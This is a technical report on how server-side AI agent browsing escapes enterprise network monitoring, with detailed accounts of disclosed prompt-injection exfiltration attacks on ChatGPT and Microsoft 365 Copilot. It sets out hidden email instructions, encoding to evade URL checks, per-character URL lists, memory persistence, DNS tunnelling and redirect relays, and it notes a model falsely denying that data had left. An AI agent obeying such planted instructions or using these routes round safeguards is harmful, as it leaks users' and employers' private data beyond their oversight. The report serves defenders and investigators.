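# Server-side agent browsing and what enterprise network monitoring cannot see

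## Where an agent's web request starts and what company monitoring watches

In server-side agent browsing, an AI assistant browses the web from its provider's computers instead of the user's. An employee types a request into ChatGPT or Claude, and a machine in a data centre opens the web pages, reads them and writes up the result. The provider is the company that runs the assistant, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The customer is the organisation whose staff use the assistant and whose data it can often read. The software that does the browsing is an agent, an AI model that carries out a task by calling tools such as a web browser or a mailbox search. Each use of a tool is a tool call.

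Most of the equipment companies use to monitor their web traffic sits on the company network or on employees' laptops. Web requests made by server-side browsing do not pass through either. A web request can carry information out as well as bring a page back, so it can be used for exfiltration, which means sending data to someone who should not have it. A web address can include extra text (parameters) after the page's name, and the site receives all of it. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a developer guide to the tool Claude uses to open pages, warns that site publishers may retain those parameters even when Anthropic retains nothing.

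### Two routes to the same page

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to compare a supplier's published terms with last year's contract. Some computer has to open the supplier's site.

On the local path, that computer is the employee's laptop. The browser, or an agent controlling it, gets the numerical address for the supplier's domain name from the company's DNS resolver, a server that can log each lookup. The request then goes through the secure web gateway, a company proxy that inspects, records and can block staff web traffic, and out through the firewall. All of these machines belong to the company or its vendors, and each can log the activity, including which laptop contacted which site, when, and how much data was transferred.

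On the server-side path, the laptop looks up the provider's domain, opens an encrypted session with it and sends the prompt. The model chooses which page to open. The provider's machines then look up the supplier's domain, request the page and pass it to the model, which may request more pages before the answer returns to the laptop through the same session. The company's firewall logs the session with the provider but has no entry for the supplier's site or any other site the agent visited.

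OpenAI's *Network recommendations for ChatGPT errors on web and apps* lists the domains that a company network has to allow for ChatGPT: chatgpt.com, openai.com, oaiusercontent.com and a couple of dozen more, some of which belong to outside services that handle payments or error reports. These same domains appear in the customer's DNS log no matter how many public pages the agent reads. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a task in the remote browser can continue after the user closes the computer, and it pauses only when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation.

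The provider has its own network perimeter. Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office tasks, and its cloud sessions run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that Anthropic creates for the session and destroys afterwards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, all traffic leaving the sandbox passes through a mandatory proxy that admits only destinations on an allowlist. The proxy does much the same job as a customer's gateway, but Anthropic runs it and holds whatever it records.

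### What each monitoring tool reads

Firewall and DNS logs are the least detailed of the company's records, and neither includes the content of what anyone sent. A firewall log holds network addresses, ports, times and byte counts, and a DNS log holds the names that devices looked up.

A secure web gateway can read much more of an employee's web traffic if the company turns on TLS inspection. TLS is the encryption behind the padlock in a browser. An inspecting gateway ends the employee's encrypted session itself, using a certificate that company laptops trust, reads the plain text, and opens a second encrypted session to the real site. It can then read full web addresses, uploads and page contents, while a gateway without inspection can usually read little more than the site's name. OpenAI warns that inspection can cause certificate errors in its macOS app and advises companies to disable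 it, if possible, for OpenAI's public domains. A company that follows this advice loses its only way to see what staff type into ChatGPT by monitoring the network.

Data-loss prevention (DLP) tools look for sensitive material such as card numbers, client names or the text of known documents. OpenAI's notes on connecting ChatGPT records to security tools divide DLP by whether data is in use on endpoints, in motion across the network, or at rest in storage. Network DLP handles data in motion. It often runs inside the gateway and needs decrypted traffic to work.

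Endpoint detection and response (EDR) uses a sensor on the laptop to monitor when programs start, access files and open connections. A cloud access security broker (CASB) tracks which cloud services staff use and what they put there, either by intercepting traffic or by connecting to a service's administrative interface. Security information and event management (SIEM) is the system a company uses to collect and search its security logs. It has no sensor of its own, so analysts can find only what the other tools or an outside supplier have sent to it.

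| Tool | Where it sits | What it reads | Request from the laptop | Request from the provider's servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS log | Company resolver | Names that devices look up | Covered | Provider's own domains only |
| Firewall log | Edge of the network | Addresses, ports, volumes | Covered | Session with the provider only |
| Secure web gateway with TLS inspection | Proxy between staff and the web | Full addresses and content | Covered | Prompt and answer only |
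| Network DLP | Usually inside the gateway | Sensitive text in decrypted traffic | Covered | What the employee uploads or receives |
| EDR | Sensor on the laptop | Programs, files, connections | Covered, with the program that made the request | The app or browser talking to the provider |
| CASB | In the traffic to cloud services, or linked to their admin interfaces | Services in use, files stored and shared | Covered for services it recognises | Use of the assistant, plus any records the provider supplies |
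| SIEM | Central log store | Whatever other systems send | Covered through the tools above | Nothing further without the provider's compliance logs |

Company monitoring can miss even agents that run locally. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a Windows detector for agents that employees run without approval. It was tested on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents and a set of harmless programs that behave the same way. Two simple rules based on behaviour alone flagged every harmless program. The detector, which also checks what service a program is talking to, flagged none of them and caught every agent in most runs. But where a provider shares a content-delivery network with unrelated services, the detector could attribute a connection only while Windows still had the DNS lookup cached, which was one to five minutes. It detected an agent that worked intermittently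 in about one scan in three. The test is too small to yield detection rates, but it does show where the detector lacks the evidence to identify an agent. Canale and Soulis did not try to detect cloud agents, because those leave no footprint on the laptop.

If a company's gateway inspects TLS traffic, the company can read what the employee asked and what the assistant answered. It cannot read the web requests that the provider's servers made in between, because those requests are not part of the session the gateway decrypts. An agent could send a clause of the contract to a stranger's server during the job and still return a good comparison of terms.

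A provider can, however, describe its requests inside the session, and Anthropic does this for developers. When a customer's own program calls Claude with web fetch switched on, the response lists each address the tool opened, with the page text and a time stamp. A company that keeps those responses has a list of destinations, and an inspecting gateway could in principle extract the same list. But the list is the provider's own account, and the customer has no independent record to check it against. It also comes too late to block a request. In a streamed response, the address appears first, then the stream pauses while Anthropic's servers fetch the page. If a gateway recognised a bad address and cut the connection, the employee would lose the answer, but this would not stop the request, because it leaves from a data centre outside the company's control.

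### Which products browse from where

Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* sorts developer tools by where the code runs. Client tools run in the customer's application, while server tools, including web search and web fetch, run on Anthropic's infrastructure. The finished products that employees use have the same division, but it is less visible.

OpenAI's cloud browser is part of ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT people use to delegate longer tasks. The browser runs on a separate remote computer and keeps its own cookies and sign-ins. Deep research, which reads many sources and compiles a report with citations, also runs on OpenAI's servers. So does the cloud version of the coding agent Codex, which runs in isolated containers managed by OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes shared agents that teams can build to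 run in the cloud on a schedule. These agents may browse when no employee is at a keyboard.

OpenAI's local options are a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension for Codex. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* recommends the extension for tasks that need the employee's existing Chrome profile and signed-in sessions. OpenAI also offered Atlas, a complete AI browser, but scheduled it to stop working on 9 August 2026 and moved its agent functions into ChatGPT and Codex, according to *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*.

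One product name can therefore cover both paths. OpenAI wrote in July that "Work on web and mobile runs in the cloud," while the desktop version can also use local files and applications. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the passage as an unsuccessful attempt at clarification. OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes separate permissions that administrators can set for Work Local and Work Cloud. A member with only the local permission cannot start cloud tasks.

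Claude Cowork is more complicated because where a session runs does not determine where its web requests start. Sessions can run on Anthropic's servers or on the employee's machine. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* lists the cloud option as on by default for Team customers and off for Enterprise customers until an owner enables it. Cowork can use a browser inside the Claude desktop app, or the employee's own Chrome through an extension. That traffic comes from the employee's machine, even if the session runs in the cloud or the employee is steering it from a phone. Web fetch runs on Anthropic's servers even when the session is local, and the customer's network egress settings (its rules on which outside destinations Cowork may contact) do not apply to it.

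Anthropic's documents are inconsistent on that last point. The architecture overview says that web fetches run on the device in a local session. The notes on Claude Desktop's allowlist setting also treat web fetch as client-side traffic, and describe only web search as server-side. The inconsistency may reflect differences between deployments. An administrator can check in a few minutes by asking the assistant to open a page on a server the company controls and seeing which network address the request came from.

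Endpoint monitoring has also expanded slightly. The architecture overview says that EDR tools cannot inspect the virtual machine in which local Cowork sessions run code. Anthropic now offers a beta, on macOS and Windows, that runs the customer's EDR sensor inside that virtual machine. The beta does not cover cloud sessions.

The site that an agent visits may learn more about the visit than the employer, whose network has no record of it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, ChatGPT's cloud browser adds a cryptographic signature and a header naming chatgpt.com to each request, so that site operators can verify where the visitor came from. An attacker who runs the site can check the same signature.

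### Connectors and hidden instructions

A connector, which OpenAI mostly calls an "app", lets the assistant read or act in another service, such as Gmail or SharePoint. The employee grants access through OAuth, a standard that lets one service act for a user in another without holding the password, and administrators decide which connections to permit, as OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* explains. Data then moves directly between the provider's servers and the connected service. Anthropic makes connector calls from its servers, and ChatGPT's connector traffic leaves from address ranges that, as OpenAI's *IP egress ranges* cautions, identify OpenAI's network and not any particular user or workspace. A document can thus go from SharePoint to the provider without crossing the customer's network. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* says eligible apps are automatically available to a research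 task where permissions and workspace settings allow, and OpenAI's *Deep research* adds that the mode only reads from them. This limit stops the agent from deleting files or sending mail through the connector, but the agent could still leak what it reads through the web. OpenAI suggests using the cloud browser to track a package with details from a connected email account, which gives one task access to both a mailbox and the open web.

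In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. This works because the model receives the user's request and the web page's text as one continuous input and cannot reliably tell which words carry authority. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) likens the agent to a "confused deputy", a computer security term for a program that misuses its legitimate powers on behalf of someone who lacks them. In the paper's sample attack, the page's description field, which a browser does not display as part of the page, instructs the assistant to verify its connection first by requesting an address on the attacker's server, with the user's secret key filled in as a parameter. *Silent Egress* tested such attacks in 480 runs on an agent built around a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, whose user had asked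 only for a summary of the page. The attack succeeded in about 89% of runs, but this rate is a poor guide to how ChatGPT or Claude would behave, since the model was weak and the secret was in plain view in its input. Checks on the assistant's final answer missed 95% of the successful leaks, which matters more for monitoring. The summary and the leak are separate outputs, so a clean summary is no evidence that nothing leaked. Researchers had already shown in 2025 that commercial assistants can leak in the same way, using ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's deep research.

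Company data was travelling outside the reach of company network monitoring long before agents existed. When an employee shares a SharePoint file with an outsider, Microsoft's servers deliver it. When a sales database synchronises with a mailing service, the two vendors exchange customer records without sending them through the company's firewall. Staff also use services that nobody approved. Canale and Soulis cite a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 78% of AI users brought their own AI tools to work. Server-side browsing may be just another example.

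An agent's server-side web requests are missing from the company's network logs, as are transfers between other cloud services. The difference is how the destination is chosen. An administrator sets up the link between the sales database and the mailing service in advance, and can review every such link in an afternoon. An employee who shares a file picks the recipient, and the file service can record the choice. An agent picks its destinations while it works, sometimes dozens in a single task, based partly on text that strangers wrote, such as search results, web pages and incoming email. Lan and colleagues compare this to server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a server into sending a request of the attacker's choosing. That older attack required some knowledge of the server's interfaces, but a sentence of ordinary English can be enough to redirect an agent.

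Providers do limit which addresses an agent can open. By default, ChatGPT asks the user before its cloud browser opens a new site. Anthropic's web fetch opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, a rule designed to keep the model from composing an address that contains private data. Willison (2026) reported that a researcher found a hole in this rule this July.

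## How data left through providers' servers in four disclosed attacks

The network security company Radware (2025) announced on 18 September that a single email could make ChatGPT's deep research mode send private data from an employee's Gmail inbox to an attacker's server. Its researchers Zvika Babo and Gabi Nakibly, with help from Maor Uziel, called the attack ShadowLeak. The employee did not have to click anything, and OpenAI's servers sent the data out, whereas in earlier attacks on the same kind of assistant the victim's own browser had sent it. Over the next nine months, researchers disclosed three more attacks in which a provider's servers carried the data at least part of the way: ZombieAgent and a leak from ChatGPT's code sandbox, both at OpenAI, and SearchLeak at Microsoft. The two companies have fixed all four flaws.

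### ShadowLeak, hop by hop

The attack in Radware's scenario works only if the employee has connected Gmail to deep research and left web search on. One tool reads private mail, the other opens web pages, and the same model controls both.

The attack in Radware's technical write-up, *ShadowLeak*, starts with an email with a dull subject line about a restructuring package. The attacker puts instructions for the agent in the email's HTML, where tiny type or white text on a white background can hide them from the reader. The customer's mail system handles the message like any other, so its filters can scan the text and its logs record the sender and the time. But the message has no attachment or malware, so a filter would have to recognize that some of the text is meant for an agent. Radware argues in a companion advisory, also titled *ShadowLeak* (2025), that pattern-matching filters are bad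 at this because an attacker can phrase the same request in endless ways.

The attacker then waits for the employee to request deep research on the day's emails, to collect everything about a new employee's paperwork. The prompt travels to OpenAI in the usual encrypted session. A gateway that inspects TLS traffic could record the prompt, but it would contain nothing suspicious.

To do the job, the agent reads the mailbox through the connector. It finds a genuine HR message with an employee's full name and home address, as well as the attacker's email, and both go into the model's input together. This traffic, like other connector traffic, doesn't cross the company network, though Google could log the access.

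Following the attacker's instructions, the agent joins the name and the address and converts them to Base64, a standard way of writing any data in 64 plain characters. "Jane Doe" becomes "SmFuZSBEb2U=", which anyone can decode in a second because Base64 is not encryption. The researchers had presented this step to the agent as a security measure. According to Radware, it worked because the model encoded the data before passing the web address to the software that makes web requests, so any check in that software received a harmless-looking string instead of a name it might have detected. Radware could only infer this from outside, but it fits the tests, in which the agent refused to put raw personal data in a web address but agreed to put encoded data there.

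Finally, the agent calls its browser tool with the attacker's URL, which has the encoded string attached. OpenAI's servers request the page, and the attacker's web server records the full URL, including the stolen data, in its ordinary access log. Deep research then continues reading and returns a report.

| Hop | Employee | Customer's tools | OpenAI | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email arrives | An ordinary-looking message | The whole message, hidden text included, in the mail system | Nothing yet | Knows that the email went out |
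| Employee asks for research | Own prompt | Session with OpenAI; the prompt too, if the gateway inspects TLS | The prompt | Nothing |
| Agent reads the mailbox | Research under way | Nothing on the network; the mail service may log the access | The messages the agent retrieved | Nothing |
| Agent encodes the data | No visible cue, by Radware's account | Nothing | The model's output, with the encoded string | Nothing |
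| OpenAI's servers request the page | No visible cue, by Radware's account | Nothing | Destination and full address | Full address, data included, arriving from an OpenAI machine |
| Report returns | The report | Session with OpenAI; the report too, if the gateway inspects TLS | The report | Nothing further |

The OpenAI column lists what passed through the company's machines. What OpenAI kept, and what a customer could get from it, are separate matters.

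The employee column may understate what an employee could have noticed. While developing the attack, the researchers read the visible parts of the model's reasoning to find out what was blocking them. They also gave the agent a pretext for opening the page by telling it that its report had to include a result from the fake lookup service. An attentive employee might therefore have noticed a stray line about a compliance check or an odd step in the reasoning. It would be unwise to rely on this, because people ask for such reports to avoid reading everything themselves. Still, these traces would have been on the employee's side of the connection, and possibly in the saved conversation.

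Radware's researchers failed several times before they found a version of the attack that worked reliably. The agent refused when they asked it outright to send personal data to an outside address, and again when they presented the request as the user's own. It treated the address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. The researchers then questioned the agent about its tools, learned the name of the function that opens pages directly, and named that function in the next email. The agent then sent some requests, and it sent more after the researchers blamed failures on a bad connection and told it to keep trying. It still sometimes left out the personal data, which the researchers solved by having the data encoded. The final email also used common phishing tactics. It repeatedly claimed authorisation, warned that the report would otherwise be deficient, and assured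 the agent that the data was public.

Radware reported a 100% success rate in repeated tests of the final method, without giving the number of tests. In its advisory, Radware also reported that an easier variant, a simple instruction with a plain address, worked about half the time. That is hard to reconcile with the flat refusals described in the write-up, unless the "simple" instruction already used some of the later tricks. The 100% figure is best read as the result for one carefully tuned email against the agent in the summer of 2025. It shows that the attack could be made reliable, but it does not measure how often deep research would follow hidden instructions in general.

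Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a platform that passes vulnerability reports to companies, and sent a more reliable variant the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it on 3 September. The attack therefore remained possible for about seven weeks after Radware reported it. Radware later confirmed that the attack no longer worked, but told SecurityWeek (*ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack*) that it believed a fairly large threat surface remained undiscovered.

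### Leaks through the employee's own browser

*AgentFlayer*, a largely similar attack on ChatGPT from the security company Zenity, starts with a document that contains instructions in white type one pixel high. An employee uploads the document and asks for a summary. ChatGPT instead searches the employee's connected Google Drive for API keys, which programs use to log in to services. It then writes an answer that includes an image with the keys in its web address. When the employee's browser requests the image to display the answer, it sends the keys as part of the request.

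To guard against this kind of attack, OpenAI had ChatGPT send each image's address to a checking service called url_safe before displaying the image. The service rejected the researchers' first server, so they moved the image to Microsoft's Azure cloud storage, which it accepted, and used Azure's logging to collect the requested addresses.

The Drive search ran between OpenAI and Google, so the company could not see it on its network. The image request, however, came from the laptop. A DNS log would have contained the name of the attacker's storage account, because Azure gives each account its own domain name. A gateway with TLS inspection would have exposed the full address, including the keys in plain text, and a DLP tool set up to recognize the format of those keys could have blocked the request. Zenity Labs did not run the attack against a company's monitoring tools, so it is unknown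 whether they would have distinguished the leak from the plentiful legitimate traffic to Azure storage.

EchoLeak was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's mail, files and chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack from the perspective of Aim Labs, the research group that found it. The attacker sends an email whose instructions seem to address the human recipient and never mention an AI, which got them past Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts. The email is long and repeats the instructions under headings for various HR topics, so that Copilot will retrieve it for many different questions. Copilot then puts the most sensitive information it can find into an image address in its answer.

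Microsoft had two more defences. A filter removed external links and images from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them in Markdown, the formatting code that chatbots use. The Copilot page also had a content security policy, a list of the domains from which a browser may load images. Aim Labs searched the listed domains for one that would forward a request, and found a Microsoft Teams address that fetched any web page named in its parameters. The browser requested the image from Teams, which then sent a request to the attacker's server.

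SecurityWeek and Radware's classification of EchoLeak as client-side is only partly right, because a Microsoft service may have made the last request. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the attacker's log would contain either a Microsoft server's address or the victim's. The customer still had a much better chance of detecting the leak than with ShadowLeak, because the browser's request to Teams contained the attacker's URL with the secret inside it. A gateway that inspected traffic to Microsoft could have recorded that request, but to stop the leak it would have had to block a request to a trusted Teams address. Microsoft deployed a fix in May 2025, four months after Aim Labs reported the flaw, and published an advisory on 11 June.

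### ZombieAgent: one character per request

To fix ShadowLeak, OpenAI restricted how ChatGPT builds web addresses. ChatGPT would open an address only exactly as it had found it, and would not add parameters even when told to. Anthropic's web fetch has a similar rule, also meant to keep private data out of addresses.

On 26 September 2025, about three weeks after OpenAI marked ShadowLeak as resolved, Babo reported a way round the restriction. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the attacker's email contains a list of ready-made web addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. The agent finds the sensitive text, converts it to lower case, and opens the addresses in the order that spells it out. To send "doe", it opens the addresses ending in d, o and e, in that order. The agent never alters an address, so it complies with OpenAI's restriction.

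This is slow because each request uses one of 37 addresses and so can convey at most log₂ 37, or about 5.2 bits. A name and street address of 40 characters takes 40 requests, whereas ShadowLeak needed one. To preserve the order of the characters, the attacker numbers the addresses, so that a0 stands for an "a" in the first position and a9 for an "a" in the tenth. The email then has to list 26 addresses for letters and 10 for digits for each position, or 360 for a block of ten characters, not counting spaces.

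The numbering also means that the agent never opens the same address twice within a block. The security blog Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests, as a defence, that OpenAI could stop an agent from visiting the same full address more than once in a session. Against a numbered list, this rule would interfere only if the stolen text was longer than the block.

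None of the 40 requests crossed the company network either, so the customer's network monitoring still could not detect them. *Radware Reveals ZombieAgent Zero-Click Vulnerability Enabling Silent AI Agent Takeover*, an announcement carried by KBI.Media, lists firewalls, secure web gateways and endpoint detection among the tools that would raise no alert. OpenAI, however, could now see its servers making dozens of nearly identical requests to one site in quick succession. That is a more unusual pattern than a single page visit, although each request on its own contained no personal data to detect.

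Babo also found a way to make the leak continue. ChatGPT has a memory feature, on by default, that keeps information about the user between conversations. Radware describes two rules that OpenAI had introduced to keep attackers from abusing it. A chat that had used connectors could not then use memory, and ChatGPT would not open an attacker's address that it found in memory. The first rule worked in only one direction, so a chat could still read memory first and use connectors afterwards.

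The attacker shares a file, the employee uploads it to ChatGPT, and hidden prompts in the file make ChatGPT save two instructions to its memory. The first is to begin every reply by finding an email with a particular subject line and doing what it asks. The second is to save any sensitive information the employee mentions. The memory refers to the email that has the web addresses but contains none itself, so OpenAI's second rule does not apply. From then on, every message the employee sends, in any new chat, triggers a leak before ChatGPT answers. The attacker could presumably change the target by sending another email with the same subject line.

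Persistence makes an investigation harder, even for someone who can read the employee's chats, because the conversation in which the data leaks does not contain the malicious file. That file came in through an earlier conversation, perhaps weeks before, and what remains of it is an entry in ChatGPT's memory and a message in the inbox. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* describes AgentForger, a later flaw that gave an attacker a more capable foothold. A crafted ChatGPT link created an autonomous agent in the employee's name. The agent inherited the employee's connected mail, storage and chat services and continued to run after the initial phishing. OpenAI has fixed that flaw too.

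In another variant of ZombieAgent, the agent collects email addresses from the inbox and leaks them to the attacker's server, which automatically sends the same malicious message to each address. This variant is somewhat less stealthy because the burst of similar emails from outside passes through the customer's mail filters, which the leak itself bypasses.

Bugcrowd reproduced ZombieAgent and forwarded it to OpenAI on 30 September. After an inquiry from Radware, Bugcrowd contacted OpenAI again on 28 October. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after the first report. Babo's findings came out on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026).

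Later that month, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explained publicly how a web address can carry data out. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes the safeguard, called Safe Url, which is designed to detect when a request would send a third party something the assistant learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. The check covers searches and page visits in deep research. In a case like ShadowLeak, the employee might now see the data before it leaves, but the employer's security team would still depend on the employee to refuse the request and tell someone about it. Embrace The Red worries that not every developer at OpenAI will know about the safeguard and build it into new features.

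### A leak that involved no web page

ChatGPT can write Python code and run it in an isolated container on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI said this container could not make direct requests to the internet, and ordinary connections did fail when researchers at the security company Check Point tried them. But code in the container could still look up domain names, as Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) explains.

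A DNS lookup can leak data even if no connection follows. To look up a name such as x.example.com, a DNS resolver eventually queries a server controlled by the owner of example.com, so the owner receives every name looked up under the domain. If the "x" is encoded text, the owner receives that text. Code in the container split the stolen data into fragments and looked up names containing them one after another, and the attacker's server reassembled the fragments.

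This attack began with a malicious prompt that a user pasted into ChatGPT, not with an email. An attacker might offer such a prompt online as a productivity trick or a way to unlock paid features, which would also explain away any strange-looking text in it. The attacker could instead build the instructions into a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that one person configures for others to use. Check Point Research built one that acted as a personal doctor. When a user uploaded a PDF of laboratory results and described some symptoms, the researchers' server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment.

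When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT incorrectly replied that it had not. According to Check Point, the model treated the container as having no way to send data out, so it did not classify the lookups as an external transfer or prompt the user for confirmation. The wrong answer matters because an employee who suspects a leak may well begin by asking the assistant about it.

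If someone used the same technique from a company laptop, the lookups would normally pass through the company's own resolver, where an analyst could find them. In this attack, OpenAI's infrastructure handled them instead. A list of the web pages the agent opened would not have revealed the leak either, because it opened none. A provider's browsing record could therefore be complete and accurate and still contain no trace of the leak, which is a problem for any customer who hopes to use that record to cover the gap.

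Check Point used DNS replies to send commands to a program already running in the container, which gave it remote control of the environment. The commands did not pass through the model, and their results went back to the attacker without appearing in the conversation. A log of every tool call would probably have included the code that opened the channel but not what the attacker did with it afterwards. Recording the channel itself would have required logging DNS queries from inside OpenAI's infrastructure.

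When Check Point Research reported the problem, OpenAI replied that it had already identified the underlying flaw internally. OpenAI finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026, and Check Point published its findings on 30 March.

### SearchLeak: two requests from the laptop, one from Bing

SearchLeak, another attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, falls between ShadowLeak and a client-side leak. *SearchLeak* (2026), by Varonis, the data security company that found it, describes an attack that takes one click. The attacker sends an employee a link to Copilot's genuine search page, with a search query already filled in as a parameter. Copilot treated the query as instructions as well as search terms. When the employee clicked the link, Copilot searched the mailbox and wrote an email's title into the address of an image. Email titles often contain one-time login codes.

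To guard against images of this kind, Microsoft had Copilot wrap its answer in a code block so that the browser would treat any markup as plain text. But Copilot added the code block only after the answer was complete. While the answer was still arriving, the browser briefly treated it as part of the page and requested the image before the code block appeared.

The page's content security policy stopped the browser from contacting the attacker's site directly, but it allowed requests to bing.com. Bing has a search-by-image feature that fetches a picture from any address the user supplies. The browser sent Bing a request containing the attacker's address, with the email title included in that address. Bing's servers then requested the picture from the attacker's site, and the attacker read the title in the site's log. Aim Labs had used Teams in the same way in EchoLeak a year earlier.

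A company with TLS inspection could have recorded two of the three requests. The URL of the clicked link contained the attacker's complete instructions, and the URL of the image request contained the stolen title in readable form. The company could not have recorded the third request, from Bing to the attacker, but it could already have recorded everything that request contained. A company that logged only domain names would have seen an employee making routine visits to Microsoft 365 and Bing. The Next Web (2026) points out that filters that check links would not have helped much, because the link led to a legitimate Microsoft domain.

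Varonis can therefore tell security teams to look for Copilot search URLs whose query contains HTML tags or instructions to put data into an image URL. A company that kept its gateway logs from the spring of 2026 can search them to find out whether anyone tried the attack on its staff. It could not use its web traffic logs to find out whether anyone tried ShadowLeak.

Microsoft's own notice was less useful to an investigator. *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), dated 4 June, rates the flaw critical, with a score of 6.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. It lists the flaw as not exploited and fully mitigated, with no action for customers to take. It includes no pattern to search for and does not state how long the flaw was open. Varonis published the details eleven days later.

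### How far the claim of "no evidence" holds

Radware worded its best-known claim about ShadowLeak more broadly in its press release, where it wrote that the attack "leaves no network level evidence," than in its advisory, where it limited the claim to evidence "at the organization's boundary." The limited claim is correct and hardly needed an experiment, since the request came from OpenAI's machines. For the same reason, the broad claim is wrong if "network" includes OpenAI's. There was also potential evidence outside the network, because the malicious email stayed in the inbox unless someone deleted it, and Google was able to log the agent's access to the mailbox.

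Radware has a reason to prefer the broad version, because it sells security products. Both of its technical write-ups invite readers to join the beta of a product that protects AI agents. It recommends continuously monitoring what agents do and comparing that with what their users wanted. The companies that disclosed the other attacks also sell security products. Reddy and Gujral, of George Washington University, do not, but their account of EchoLeak relies heavily on Aim Labs.

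There is little reason to doubt the flaws themselves. OpenAI acknowledged ShadowLeak, Bugcrowd reproduced ZombieAgent, OpenAI had found the DNS problem on its own, and Microsoft issued advisories for EchoLeak and SearchLeak. The success rates and claims such as "nearly impossible to detect" have no similar confirmation.

The attacks were demonstrations by researchers, and there are no known victims. A Radware spokesperson told The Record (*OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*) that the company had not seen anyone exploit ShadowLeak in the wild. But Radware could not monitor OpenAI's servers, and customers who lost data this way would have received no alert, so the lack of known victims is little evidence that criminals never used the attack. OpenAI could search whatever records it had kept for requests that fitted the pattern. In its comment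 to The Record, it confirmed that it had received the report through its bug bounty programme and welcomed such research, but did not mention a search.

Microsoft's assurances carry more weight because it runs Copilot, Teams and Bing, so in both attacks it could examine the relay as well as the assistant. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak had affected no customers, and Microsoft's advisory lists SearchLeak as not exploited. The advisory does not explain how Microsoft checked. OpenAI has given no such assurance about ShadowLeak, so a company that wants to know whether the attack reached its staff in the summer of 2025 would have to start by looking for the email, which may no longer be in the mailbox.

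## What a customer's own records still show

A company that suspects a leak through an assistant can begin investigating without the provider's help. It can search its mail for the hidden instructions, check which mailboxes and files the agent opened, and examine the employee's laptop and the session with the provider. None of these sources contains the request that carried the data out, but together they can help the company narrow down what happened.

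### The email that carried the instructions

A malicious email is easiest to find when researchers have already published the attack. An investigator looking for ShadowLeak in old mail knows to expect HTML with invisible text, a web address and instructions meant for an assistant. To find the first copy, the investigator has to search the raw HTML, because the displayed email shows only what the employee saw. Invisible text alone is a poor search term, since ordinary newsletters use it to control the preview line in an inbox. A ZombieAgent email would stand out more because it contains hundreds of nearly identical web addresses. Once the investigator finds one copy, the senders, recipients and times in the delivery log are enough to find the others.

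The email proves only that someone attempted an attack. Radware's early test emails also reached the agent, but it refused to follow their instructions. If the instructions came from a web page instead, the mail system has no record of them, and the page may have changed by the time anyone looks.

### Which messages the agent opened

A connector reads Gmail as a registered app with its own identifier, so Google can distinguish it from the employee. Google's *OAuth log events* describes a log where administrators can see which outside apps each employee uses and each time someone authorises an app to access account data. An investigator can use it to check whether the employee had connected ChatGPT to Gmail before the suspected leak. Google's *Access Evaluation log events* describes a log of which company policies affected an app's access, which may explain why nothing blocked the connector.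 Both logs deal with permission, but the investigator also needs to know what the agent read.

Gmail has a separate log for mailbox activity. According to Google's *Gmail log events*, an entry can include the name of the app that acted, the OAuth client ID of a third-party app, and whether the app was impersonating a user. The log also has fields for an agent's name and ID, although the case Google describes is an automated flow built in its own Workspace Studio.

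Google logs individual reads by its own assistant. Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025) introduced a "message content accessed" event, which Gmail logs when the Gemini app, or Gemini inside Google's office programs, opens a message for a user. Google added the event because customers wanted more detail about what Gemini was reading. It also made the Gmail log available to more customers and through an API, so a company can copy the entries into its SIEM.

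The announcement is about Gemini, so ChatGPT and Claude may not trigger the same event. Gmail can attribute some actions to an outside app through the field for third-party client IDs, but it may not log every message the app opens. In Microsoft 365, the mailbox audit event MailItemsAccessed can identify individual messages that a mail client or app opened. In either system, an administrator can find out how a connector appears in the log by having the assistant read a message with an unusual subject line and then searching for it. The same test works for a file in SharePoint or GitHub. It is best done before an incident, because some of Google's investigation tools depend on the customer's Workspace edition, and upgrading later may not recover past events.

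Even a complete list of reads may not reveal an attack. In Radware's scenario, the employee asked for research on the day's mail, so the agent had good reason to open the HR message whose contents it then leaked, and the log would look the same if the attack had failed.

An unusual pattern of reads could be more revealing, such as an agent opening payroll messages as well when asked to summarize a sales thread. ZombieAgent's persistent version should leave a clearer pattern, because the instruction in ChatGPT's memory made it look up the same email at the start of every chat. A log of individual reads might show one old message opened repeatedly over several weeks. Radware did not test this detection method, so it is worth trying but unproven.

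### What the encrypted session gives away

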